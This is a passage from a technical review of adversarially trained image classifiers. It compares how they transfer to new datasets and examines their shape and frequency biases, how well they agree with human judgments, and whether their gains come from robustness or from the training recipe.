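| Birds (Birdsnap) | 48.40% | 50.75% | +2.35 | 75.90% | 76.41% | +0.51 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | +2.29 | 86.54% | 87.92% | +1.38 |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | +0.22 | 97.13% | 96.94% | −0.19 |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | +0.16 | 94.43% | 94.36% | −0.07 |
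| Textures (DTD) | 70.32% | 70.38% | +0.06 | 76.11% | 77.05% | +0.94 |

With fixed features, the best robust network does at least as well as the best standard one on all twelve datasets. On CIFAR-10, it cuts the error rate from 18.7% to 4.5%. But the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and the two networks tie on the texture, flower and pet datasets.

The advantage of robust features mostly disappears when the developer fine-tunes the whole network. The average gain falls from 5.2 points to 0.75, and on four datasets the robust and standard networks score within 0.2 points of each other. Fine-tuning also helps far more than switching to a robust network. On cars, a standard network gets 44.5% with frozen features and 91.4% after full fine-tuning, while a robust network with frozen features gets 51.4%. Robust pretraining is therefore most useful to developers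 who lack the resources to fine-tune, or who want several tasks to share one frozen network.

Salman and colleagues also used their ResNet-50s to initialise systems for object detection, which draws a box around each object and names it, and instance segmentation, which outlines each object's pixels. On the PASCAL VOC and COCO benchmarks, the best robust network beat the standard one on every task. For VOC, this compares the best of twelve robust networks with a single standard one. For COCO, they ran full training only from the three budgets that had done best in shorter runs. Their standard ResNet-50 also differs slightly from the one for which the detection software's default settings were designed, and it performs worse in that software. Compared with that original network, the robust ones still did better except on COCO object detection, where they trailed by only 0.07 points of average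 precision.

### Choosing ε separately for each dataset

Salman and colleagues tried many values of ε and reported the best one for each dataset, which gave robust networks more chances to score well by luck. To guard against this, they chose ε using one set of random seeds and then measured accuracy for only that ε with a separate set.

Retraining the new classifier with different seeds removes the effect of chance in that training, but not in the pretrained network or the test images. A pretrained network that happens to suit a dataset will still suit it under new seeds. This hardly matters for CIFAR, where the gains are so large and all nine robust ResNet-50s beat the standard one on both CIFAR datasets. It matters more for gains of two or three points.

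The detailed fixed-feature results allow a comparison that avoids this problem by using the same ε for every dataset. With ε = 0.5, the robust ResNet-50 beats the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, aircraft, cars and Caltech-101, but loses by 0.8 to 2.9 points on the other seven datasets. The claim that robust networks match or beat standard ones on every dataset therefore depends on choosing ε for each task. A developer can do that with some held-out images, but needs networks pretrained at a range of ε values.

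Many of the robust networks that transfer best are also barely robust. On nine of the twelve datasets, the robust network with the highest fixed-feature score has an ε of 0.05 or less. In the widest architecture, moving from standard training to ε = 0.01 raises CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9%, and accuracy also improves on most other datasets. Robustness to such a tiny perturbation seems unlikely to have this effect, and a difference between the two pretraining runs might explain it equally well.

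### Accuracy and robustness as separate factors

To reconcile their results with Kornblith's rule, Salman and colleagues proposed that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. Adversarial training raises robustness but lowers ImageNet accuracy, so its overall effect on transfer can be positive or negative, and transfer accuracy need not be linearly related to ImageNet accuracy.

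They tested the first part by training six other architectures with ε = 3, then fine-tuning each network fully on CIFAR-10.

| Architecture | Standard: ImageNet | Standard: CIFAR-10 | Robust (ε = 3): ImageNet | Robust: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 77.37% | 97.84% | 66.12% | 98.67% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32% | 97.47% | 65.92% | 98.22% |
| VGG16 | 73.66% | 96.08% | 56.78% | 97.27% |
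| MobileNet-v2 | 65.26% | 95.86% | 50.05% | 96.91% |
| ShuffleNet | 64.25% | 95.82% | 42.87% | 96.23% |
| MNASNet | 60.97% | 95.55% | 41.03% | 95.99% |

In a linear fit, ImageNet accuracy explains 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the robust networks (R² = 0.97) and 79% among the standard ones. The slopes are similar, with ten more points on ImageNet corresponding to about 1.0 more points on CIFAR-10 for robust networks and 1.2 for standard ones. Robust networks therefore also follow Kornblith's rule that higher ImageNet accuracy goes with better transfer, but they score higher on CIFAR-10 than standard networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. Salman and colleagues infer that adversarial training methods that lose less clean accuracy should improve transfer further.

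The results for six other target datasets are more mixed. ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer better among the robust networks than among the standard ones on CIFAR-100 (R² of 0.97 against 0.82) and marginally better on Caltech-256 (0.99 against 0.98), but worse on Caltech-101, cars, flowers and pets. With only six networks, one bad run can change R² a lot, and the robust MNASNet got 27% on flowers, where the other robust networks got over 91%. A more reliable finding is that ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy rise together on all seven datasets. At ε = 3, however, all six architectures transfer worse to Caltech-256, cars, flowers and pets than their standard versions do, so the lost accuracy outweighs any benefit from robustness on those datasets.

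It is harder to test whether robustness helps at equal ImageNet accuracy, because adversarial training nearly always lowers clean accuracy, so a robust network that matches a standard one is usually larger. The robust ResNet-50 with ε = 1 (70.4% on ImageNet) closely matches the standard ResNet-18 (69.8%). With fixed features, the robust network is 17 points better on CIFAR-10, 23 points better on CIFAR-100, and 2 to 5 points better on aircraft, cars, food and the two Caltech sets. The two networks tie on scenes and birds, and the robust one is 1 to 3 points worse on flowers, pets and textures. Its larger size may account for some of the gains but cannot explain the losses, so on those last three datasets this comparison contradicts the claim that robustness helps at equal accuracy.

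### Few labelled images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) studied transfer when labelled images are scarce in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, which appeared in the same month as Salman and colleagues' paper. They started from one standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, trained with an L2 budget of 3 and L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Their six target datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

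They drew random subsets of 100 to 25,600 training images from each dataset. They retrained the last layer together with the last 0, 1, 3 or 9 convolutional blocks, each a group of three layers, and kept the rest frozen. Repeating every combination with 10 or 20 random seeds gave 14,400 fine-tuned networks.

The standard network and the robust network trained with an L2 budget both did best with three blocks retrained. In that setting the robust network was more accurate on all six datasets. Its lead was larger with fewer images, and largest on house numbers and Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. It also learned faster, and with 3,200 images it was ahead after 11 epochs of fine-tuning. The L2-trained network beat both networks trained with L-infinity budgets.

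Utrera and colleagues then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects a network's prediction on a given test image, to look for an explanation. On CIFAR-10, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network, against 55.1% for the standard one. The robust network was only about 5 points more accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap. For example, when the test image was a blue car, the most influential training image was a similar blue car for the robust network and a red truck for the standard one. These results fit the hypothesis that robust features are closer to the ones people use, but they don't establish that such features cause better transfer.

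Utrera and colleagues enlarged the tiny pictures in all six datasets to ImageNet size. Salman and colleagues also found the largest gains on enlarged small images, so the Utrera study adds strong evidence about transfer when labels are scarce but little about detailed photographs.

### The disagreement over CIFAR-10

A year earlier, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) had found in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* that robust ImageNet networks transfer worse. They had a different aim, which was to make a network resist attack on a new task without the extra computation of adversarial training on that task. To do this, they froze a robust network and trained a new last layer on ordinary images.

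The robust ResNet-50, trained with an L-infinity budget of 5/255, kept some of its resistance to attack when transferred to CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 22.7% of images attacked within the same budget, whereas the standard network got almost none right. On unattacked images, the standard network was more accurate, scoring 90.5% against 88.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.8% against 68.9% on CIFAR-100.

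Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, and also retrained the normalisation layer before the classifier. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Budget of the robust network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | L2, ε = 3 | 79.6% | 94.8% |
| Salman and colleagues | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.2% | 93.4% |
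| Terzi and colleagues | L2, ε = 3 | 84.7% | 93.8% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | L-infinity, 5/255 | 90.5% | 88.3% |

Utrera and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of norm, since their own L2-trained network does transfer better than the standard one. The norm cannot be the whole explanation, because the L-infinity network of Salman and colleagues beats its standard counterpart by 15 points. Scores vary more between studies for the standard network (by up to 12 points) than for the robust ones (by less than 7). Differences in how each group enlarged and cropped the small images, or trained the last layer, may be responsible.

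The size of the CIFAR gain depends heavily on the baseline. The 95.5% reported by Salman and colleagues would be a gain of 5 points instead of 14 if compared with the standard network of Shafahi and colleagues. Robust features would still be better, but by a margin closer to those on the other datasets.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the whole network on ordinary images destroys its resistance to attack. To prevent this, they added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the original robust network. When they transferred a robust network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, freezing all the features gave 72.1% clean accuracy and 17.7% under attack. A very weak penalty gave 89.1% and 0.6%, and a moderate one gave 79.4% and 17.6%. The moderate penalty therefore recovered some of the lost clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

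*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a theoretical result with a similar tradeoff in a much simpler setting. It analyses simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Adversarial pretraining makes them robust on tasks absent from pretraining, and standard pretraining cannot match this robustness even with unlimited data. But adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. The result supports the finding that robustness carries over to new tasks, though it gives no reason to expect higher accuracy on unattacked images.

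### Information the original task does not need

Robust pretraining can make a network worse at its original task but better at others. To explain this, Terzi and colleagues argue that robust networks keep information about an image that their own classifier doesn't use. A new classifier trained on the same features can use that information.

Their starting point is how much the features z change when an image x changes slightly. They treat the features as noisy and measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For a small change δ of length ε, the worst case is approximately

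$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1(x)$$

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix describing the features' sensitivity to each direction of change in the image. Adversarial training keeps this worst case small, which limits how much detail about the image the classifier can effectively use. The loss of detail costs accuracy on the original task. The network nevertheless retains enough of the image to allow an approximate reconstruction.

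Terzi and colleagues infer that standard features should work better on tasks close to the original and robust features on distant ones, and their experiments fit this. With an ImageNet network and ε = 3, robust features raised accuracy from 50.5% to 76.9% on house numbers and from 93.9% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. They lowered it from 53.6% to 35.9% on birds, from 72.8% to 63.1% on indoor scenes, and from 88.4% to 66.3% on dogs, a dataset whose photographs come from ImageNet. The gap between robust and standard networks also correlated with a measure of the distance between datasets.

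However, the distant datasets in the ImageNet experiment are also the ones with tiny images, so the effect of distance is hard to separate from that of image detail. Salman and colleagues got gains on birds and scenes with much smaller perturbation budgets, so the losses partly reflect the choice of ε = 3. The mathematics concerns how sensitive features are. Terzi and colleagues support the intuitive step from there to better transfer with experiments, but they do not prove it.

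### Filtering out weak signals

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, prove that adversarial training improves transfer in a simplified model of pretraining. The model has T source tasks, each with two classes labelled y = +1 or −1. An example from task t is x = yμ_t + noise, a vector with p coordinates. The class centres μ_t of all tasks, including the target task, lie in one shared r-dimensional subspace, where r is much smaller than p. If pretraining finds this subspace, the target task needs only a few examples.

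Pretraining fits one linear classifier β_t, of length at most 1, to each source task and then extracts the r main directions that the classifiers share. Let m_t be the average of y·x over the training examples of task t, which is a noisy estimate of μ_t. The loss without an attacker is −⟨β, m_t⟩, so standard training sets β_t to the unit vector in the direction of m_t. The vector for a task with a weak signal is as long as the vector for a task with a strong one, even though noise has distorted the weak task's direction more.

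As in the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, the attack penalises the size of the weights. With an L2 budget, the loss becomes

$$-\langle\beta,m_t\rangle+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2$$

For a classifier pointing along m_t, this equals −‖β‖₂(‖m_t‖₂ − ε). If m_t is longer than ε, the best classifier is the same as before. If it is shorter, the best classifier is zero, and the task no longer contributes to the shared directions. Adversarial training drops the weak tasks and learns the subspace from the strong ones, where noise matters less. Accuracy on the dropped source tasks collapses but the features improve, so a network can lose source accuracy and still gain transfer accuracy.

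For an L-infinity attack, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The best classifier gives zero weight to every coordinate of m_t smaller than ε and shrinks the others, which removes coordinates that contain only noise. If the signal occupies about s of the p coordinates, a term in the error that grew with √p now grows with s, apart from logarithmic factors. The gain is large when s² is much smaller than p.

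The L2 result requires some tasks to have a much stronger signal than others, and a perturbation budget that falls between the signal strengths of the two groups. The L-infinity result requires a sparse signal. Deng and colleagues show that when the signal is equally strong in all tasks and isn't sparse, standard training is close to the best possible, so adversarial training cannot improve much on it.

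The proof does not apply directly to ImageNet pretraining, which involves a single task with 1,000 classes and a deep nonlinear network. Photographs are also sparse mainly after a mathematical transformation, whereas the attacker's limit applies to pixels. In the experiments, adversarial training with an L2 budget of 1 raised a ResNet-18's transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 82.8% when pretraining used only a tenth of ImageNet. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test its mechanism, since nobody measured whether the network had discarded weak signals.

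### Regularisation instead of robustness

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that adversarial training helps transfer because it acts as regularisation, meaning it limits which functions a network can learn. They dispute that robustness itself is responsible.

Let f be the pretrained feature extractor, drawn from a set F of functions that the training method can produce, and let g be the simple classifier on top. The transfer gap is the loss on the target task, with the best possible g, minus the loss on the source task. Xu and colleagues prove that

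$$\text{transfer gap}\;\le\;\sup_{f\in F}\Big|\inf_{g}\ell_S(g\circ f)-\inf_{g}\ell_T(g\circ f)\Big|$$

where ℓ_S and ℓ_T are the losses on the source and target tasks. The proof is short. The source loss of the trained network cannot be lower than the loss with the best g, so the gap is at most the difference between the two best losses for this particular f. That difference cannot exceed the largest one over all of F. Stronger regularisation makes F smaller, which can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged.

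The bound doesn't include robustness, and a toy example shows why robustness need not affect transfer. Suppose all real images lie on a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. An attacker can move an image off this surface, where a network's behavior has no effect on its accuracy on real images from either task. Two networks can therefore transfer equally well but differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

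Xu and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18s, transferring from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to house numbers. When they changed the size of the last layer's weights in a way that constrained the feature extractor more tightly, relative transfer improved and resistance to attack fell. The two had a correlation of about −0.9. Adding random noise to the training images also improved relative transfer. Utrera and colleagues had also found that random noise helps on all six of their datasets, though less than adversarial training does.

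The theory is limited because it bounds only the gap between target and source loss. A constraint so tight that the network learns little would give a small gap but poor accuracy on both tasks. The main experimental score has the same weakness. It subtracts source accuracy from target accuracy, so a network that gets 10 points worse on ImageNet and stays the same on CIFAR-10 scores 10 points higher. Xu and colleagues also found that, in some cases, networks with ordinary regularisation had higher absolute target accuracy than both standard and adversarially trained networks. Their experiments show that a network can have a small transfer gap without resisting attacks, but not that regularisation explains the gains in the table of twelve datasets.

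## Whether reliance on shape explains the pattern

Regularisation might explain why robust features work well on new tasks, but not why robust networks gain accuracy on cartoons and lose it on unusual viewpoints. The usual explanation for this pattern is that adversarial training makes a network rely more on an object's shape and coarse structure and less on its surface texture. A change of 4/255 per pixel can disrupt fine texture, such as fur or woven cloth, but it barely affects an outline. A network that resists such changes would therefore depend on outlines, which often survive when an artist redraws the object.

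If reliance on shape explains the pattern, robust networks should gain accuracy on renditions and sketches. They should gain nothing on ImageNetV2, where textures stay the same, and little on new viewpoints, which change the outline. Reliance on shape should also predict accuracy on renditions and sketches no matter how a network acquired it.

### The cue-conflict test

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard measure of shape bias in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat's silhouette covered in elephant skin. A network that classifies this image as a cat rather than an elephant has relied on shape rather than texture.

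The set contains 1,280 images in 16 broad classes. Researchers group a network's 1,000 ImageNet outputs into these classes, count the answers that match the shape (n_s) and those that match the texture (n_t), and ignore all others:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People score about 0.96 and a standard ResNet-50 about 0.21. The score is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a network recognises either cue.

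### Robust networks on images without texture

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with robust versions trained at an L2 budget of 3. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.26 to 0.65 for AlexNet, from 0.25 to 0.66 for GoogLeNet and from 0.22 to 0.70 for ResNet-50.

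They then removed one cue at a time. To destroy shape, they cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the patches. To remove texture, they repainted photographs in random styles, reduced them to pure black and white, or kept only the object's silhouette. The table gives the standard version's accuracy first, then the robust version's.

| Network | Shuffled patches | Repainted | Black and white | Silhouette |
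|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 34.6% → 16.9% | 6.3% → 9.1% | 20.1% → 35.3% | 7.7% → 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 49.7% → 31.2% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 10.2% → 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0% → 34.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

The robust networks do much worse when shape is removed, and they do better in eight of the nine comparisons when texture is removed. This is good evidence that they depend more on shape, at least for an L2 budget of this size. But the test uses only photographs that both versions label correctly before any change, which for ResNet-50 is 27,343 of the 50,000 validation images. This removes most of the effect of lower clean accuracy, so the gains resemble a positive ρ more than a positive τ.

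The networks' individual units look less like shape detectors. Chen and colleagues matched each unit to the visual concept it responds to best. The robust GoogLeNet has about twice as many colour detectors as the standard one and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. When they switched off units in the robust AlexNet one at a time, the texture detectors mattered about equally for answers based on shape and answers based on texture. A network can therefore favour shape on images where shape and texture conflict without having more object detectors.

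### Low image frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a dark animal against a pale sky, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Liu and colleagues measured how much detail the networks in ARES-Bench need. They blurred each image with a low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above a cutoff, and found the lowest cutoff at which the network still gave the correct label. A network's frequency bias is the average cutoff over the images it labels correctly without blur:

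$$f_{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i)$$

Here N′ is the number of those images and f_c(x_i) is a cutoff that preserves the correct label of image x_i. A lower value means the network needs less detail.

| Architecture | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.0 | 24.9 |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| Swin-B | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 |

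Robust networks have a lower frequency bias in every family tested. Part of the difference may come from the choice of images, because a robust network labels fewer photographs correctly, and those may be easy ones that are also easy to classify after blurring. But the differences are large and consistent with how adversarial training works, since attacks on ImageNet networks mostly alter high frequencies.

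The link to renditions is weaker. Among nine pairs of standard and robust networks from the ResNet, ViT, XCiT and Swin families, the three XCiT pairs have the smallest drops in frequency bias and the smallest gains on ImageNet-R. But ResNet-50's frequency bias falls further than ViT-B's, and its gain on ImageNet-R is less than a third as large. Across all nine pairs, the drop and the gain have a correlation of about 0.5, which is weak evidence with so few pairs.

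Liu and colleagues conclude that robust networks are more shape-biased because low frequencies commonly carry the shapes of objects. Shape bias and low-frequency bias are related but distinct. Gavrikov and Keuper measured low-frequency bias as the share of a network's accuracy that remains when images keep only their lowest frequencies. Across their 48 ResNet-50s, this measure had a correlation of 0.66 with shape bias. But a network trained only on repainted images has a higher shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.81 versus 0.21) and a lower low-frequency bias (0.56 versus 0.63).

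Coarse structure also includes the background. The lake behind a duck is a large, smooth region that remains visible after blurring, so a network that uses low frequencies could rely on the lake as easily as on the bird. This would fit the finding that L2-robust networks rely more on backgrounds, which is hard to explain if adversarial training simply directs a network to the object's shape.

### Shape bias and accuracy in 48 ResNet-50s

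If shape explains the gains, networks with more shape bias should be more accurate on renditions and sketches. Gavrikov and Keuper could test this because their networks share one architecture and differ only in training. They grouped ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet, a set of repainted photographs, as "concepts". The table lists their adversarially trained networks in order of shape bias, except the four with the smallest L2 budgets. The last column gives the average accuracy over the three sets.

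| Budget | Shape bias | Stylized ImageNet | Mean of the three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0.21 | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| L2, 0.25 | 0.34 | 40.9% | 34.8% |
| L-infinity, 0.5/255 | 0.37 | 43.9% | 36.0% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.41 | 43.9% | 35.7% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 0.45 | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| L2, 1 | 0.48 | 44.1% | 35.6% |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 0.54 | 45.8% | 36.1% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.62 | 43.3% | 34.7% |
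| L2, 3 | 0.65 | 41.8% | 33.2% |
| L2, 5 | 0.69 | 39.0% | 29.8% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.72 | 40.0% | 31.1% |

Accuracy rises with shape bias, peaks at around 0.5 and then falls, and the curve is nearly the same for both norms. The most shape-biased network does no better than the control. The peak also varies by test set, at about 0.34 for sketches, 0.45 for renditions and 0.54 for repainted photographs. If reliance on shape explained the pattern, we would expect accuracy on sketches to peak at the highest shape bias, because sketches contain the least texture of the three.

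This curve doesn't prove that too much shape bias is harmful. As the budget grows, shape bias rises but clean accuracy falls, and that loss could eventually outweigh a steady benefit from shape.

The correlations differ sharply between robust networks and the rest, so pooling all 48 networks would hide the pattern in each group. For the 15 networks in the adversarial series, including the control, the published figures give a rank correlation of almost exactly −1 between shape bias and clean accuracy. Between shape bias and the mean of the three concept sets, it is about 0.02, because the rise and the fall cancel out. The other 33 networks were trained with augmented images, contrastive objectives or newer recipes. Among these, Gavrikov and Keuper found that shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on the concept sets, but not with accuracy on ordinary photographs or corrupted images,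 or with resistance to attack.

Spatial frequency is no better than shape as a general explanation. Among the 33 non-robust networks, low-frequency bias correlates moderately with accuracy in every category except ordinary photographs. Among robust networks, accuracy on the concept sets again rises and then falls as low-frequency bias increases. Across all 48 networks, those that classify images better from high frequencies alone tend to be more accurate in every category except resistance to attack. Robust networks have almost none of this ability. Fine detail therefore seems useful even on test sets where accuracy supposedly depends on coarse structure, although even the strongest network labels only 9% of images correctly from high frequencies.

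Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the biases they tested can explain generalization on its own. They also warn that all their robust networks were trained with the same settings except for the attack, so the study cannot show whether shape plays a causal role.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports a similar split for networks trained on augmented data. Higher shape bias usually came with better accuracy on images in changed styles and worse accuracy on noisy ones.

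### Doubts about the measure

All of these correlations depend on the cue-conflict score, and two recent studies question what it measures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. The transferred texture also carries colour and fragments of outline. A network could therefore choose the texture's class because the image contains more evidence for it.

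They suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when they shuffled large patches, which disrupts the overall outline. When they shuffled small patches, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. By this test, standard networks depend mainly on local shape, so "from texture to shape" may be a poor description of what adversarial training does. However, the main comparison includes no robust network, so it cannot show what adversarial training changes.

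Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, did test robust networks. They built a set of 6,000 images that show either a clean shape or a clean texture, in 20 classes that people recognise easily from that cue, such as hourglasses by shape and strawberries by texture. For each image, they noted the rank r of the correct label among all of the network's outputs, and then averaged 1/r:

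$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. Unlike the cue-conflict score, this method distinguishes a network that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures from one that recognises 8% and 2%.

On the cue-conflict images, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a significantly higher shape preference than the baseline (p = 0.00005). On the new images the difference was not significant (p = 0.49), and the robust networks were no more sensitive to either cue.

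This is weaker evidence against the shape explanation than it may seem. Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark partly by whether it matched their expectations, and they expected adversarial training to leave shape preference unchanged. Their sensitivity score also reflects the drop in clean accuracy, an effect that Chen and colleagues largely removed by how they selected images. A robust network could use shape more than its clean accuracy predicts and still recognise no more shapes than the standard network. The two results are compatible if adversarial training mostly reduces the use of texture and adds little ability to recognise shape.

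### Robust networks and human judgments

The shape explanation often comes with a broader claim that robust networks recognize objects more as people do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) includes an adversarially trained network whose shape bias is well below the human range. The network's internal features, like those of the standard network, group images mainly by scene rather than by object shape.

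A later study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim more directly. It used four robust ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L), all with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. For pairs of these classifiers, a search procedure adjusted an image generator's input until the two gave the picture different labels with high confidence, such as "golden retriever" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments for each of the 1,008 pictures.

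On images designed to make a robust network and another classifier disagree, each robust network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people gave the same answer, no network's agreement with them differed reliably from 50%.

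The average over the four must be 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and exactly one of them matches any given person. None of the four stood out, which is informative because a network with human-like category boundaries could have reached about 86% and left the others far below chance.

Reznik and colleagues avoided this constraint by also testing 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. The networks' answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people's answers matched one another's 81.3% of the time. Neither clean nor adversarial accuracy predicted which of the 17 matched people best.

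The study includes no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgment. Earlier experiments with small images suggest that it does, because people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a standard network disagreed. Robust networks may therefore be closer to people than standard networks are, but still far from them. The generated pictures, like cartoons, lie well outside the small neighbourhoods of real photographs that adversarial training covers, so human-like vision is a poor explanation for the gains on renditions.

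### How much of the gain shape can explain

Shape bias is more useful for predicting ρ than accuracy. The next table compares four of the ResNet-50s from Gavrikov and Keuper. One was trained on images distorted by the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, one on noisy images, one on adversarial images and one only on photographs repainted in artistic styles. The values of ρ, in points, are approximate because they come from the two-point lines used earlier for renditions and sketches. This is especially true for the network trained on repainted photographs, whose clean accuracy is furthest below the range of the lines.

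| Training images | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 46.8% | +11.6 | +9.8 |
| Noisy | 0.51 | 67.2% | 36.6% | +13.5 | +6.5 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.1% | 39.3% | +13.9 | +8.0 |
| Repainted | 0.81 | 60.2% | 40.2% | +23.7 | +21.1 |

Three networks have a shape bias close to 0.5. Their accuracies on renditions differ by 10 points, but their ρ values differ by just over 2, which is within the scatter of standard networks. The network with the highest shape bias has the highest ρ on both sets without any adversarial training, although its training on artistic styles may help it directly.

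Shape bias and ρ on ImageNet-R also have a correlation of about 0.9 across the 12 networks trained on augmented images. The correlation falls to about 0.6 without the networks trained with noise and with DeepAugment and AugMix. In the L-infinity series, both shape bias and ρ rise with the budget.

Reliance on shape, or at least reduced reliance on texture, is a plausible partial explanation for why robust networks do better on renditions and sketches than their clean accuracy predicts. Whether they also beat the standard network depends on how much clean accuracy they lost in training, which shape bias does not determine. A network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has about the same shape bias as one adversarially trained at 2/255, but it keeps a clean accuracy of 75.8%, so its accuracy on renditions is 7.5 points higher.

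## Whether the gain comes from adversarial robustness or from the training recipe

A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, without adversarial images, classifies renditions more accurately than every robust ResNet-50 in the L-infinity series of Gavrikov and Keuper. The gains of adversarially trained networks on renditions and sketches may therefore have little to do with resisting attack. The standard networks used for comparison may be weak baselines, or the robust training recipes may include stronger augmentation or longer training. Adversarial images may also help by adding variety to the training data, whether or not the network becomes robust.

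Liu and colleagues suspect the last of these for the vision transformer (ViT). A convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, for instance that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn such regularities from data, so extra training images of almost any kind may help it.

### The weak baseline of ViT-B

ViT-B has one of the largest gains in ARES-Bench. Adversarial training raises its accuracy from 32.8% to 50.7% on ImageNet-R and from 23.7% to 35.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. But the standard ViT-B is poorly fitted. Its clean accuracy is no better than a ResNet-50's, and the standard ViT-L, more than three times its size, is slightly less accurate than ViT-B.

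The benchmark also includes better-trained versions of ViT-B. One was first trained on ImageNet-21K (14 million images in about 21,000 classes), and another started from a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. The values of ρ, in points, come from the two-point lines used earlier and are rounded because a difference of a few points means little.

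| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ρ | ImageNet-Sketch | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, standard | 75.8% | 32.8% | −2 | 23.7% | +1 |
| ViT-B, robust | 73.4% | 50.7% | +19 | 35.7% | +16 |
| ViT-B, MAE | 83.6% | 49.8% | −2 | 36.4% | −2 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | 84.6% | 56.8% | +3 | 43.0% | +2 |
| ConvNeXt-L, standard | 84.3% | 53.5% | 0 | 40.1% | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 78.1% | 59.4% | +20 | 45.1% | +19 |
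| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21K | 86.6% | 64.2% | +4 | 49.9% | +3 |

The robust ViT-B's 18-point gain on renditions shrinks to 1 point when it is compared with the MAE network, and its 12-point gain on sketches disappears. It trails the ImageNet-21K network by 6 points on renditions and 7 on sketches. Most of its apparent benefit therefore comes from training a ViT-B properly, which other methods do without losing clean accuracy.

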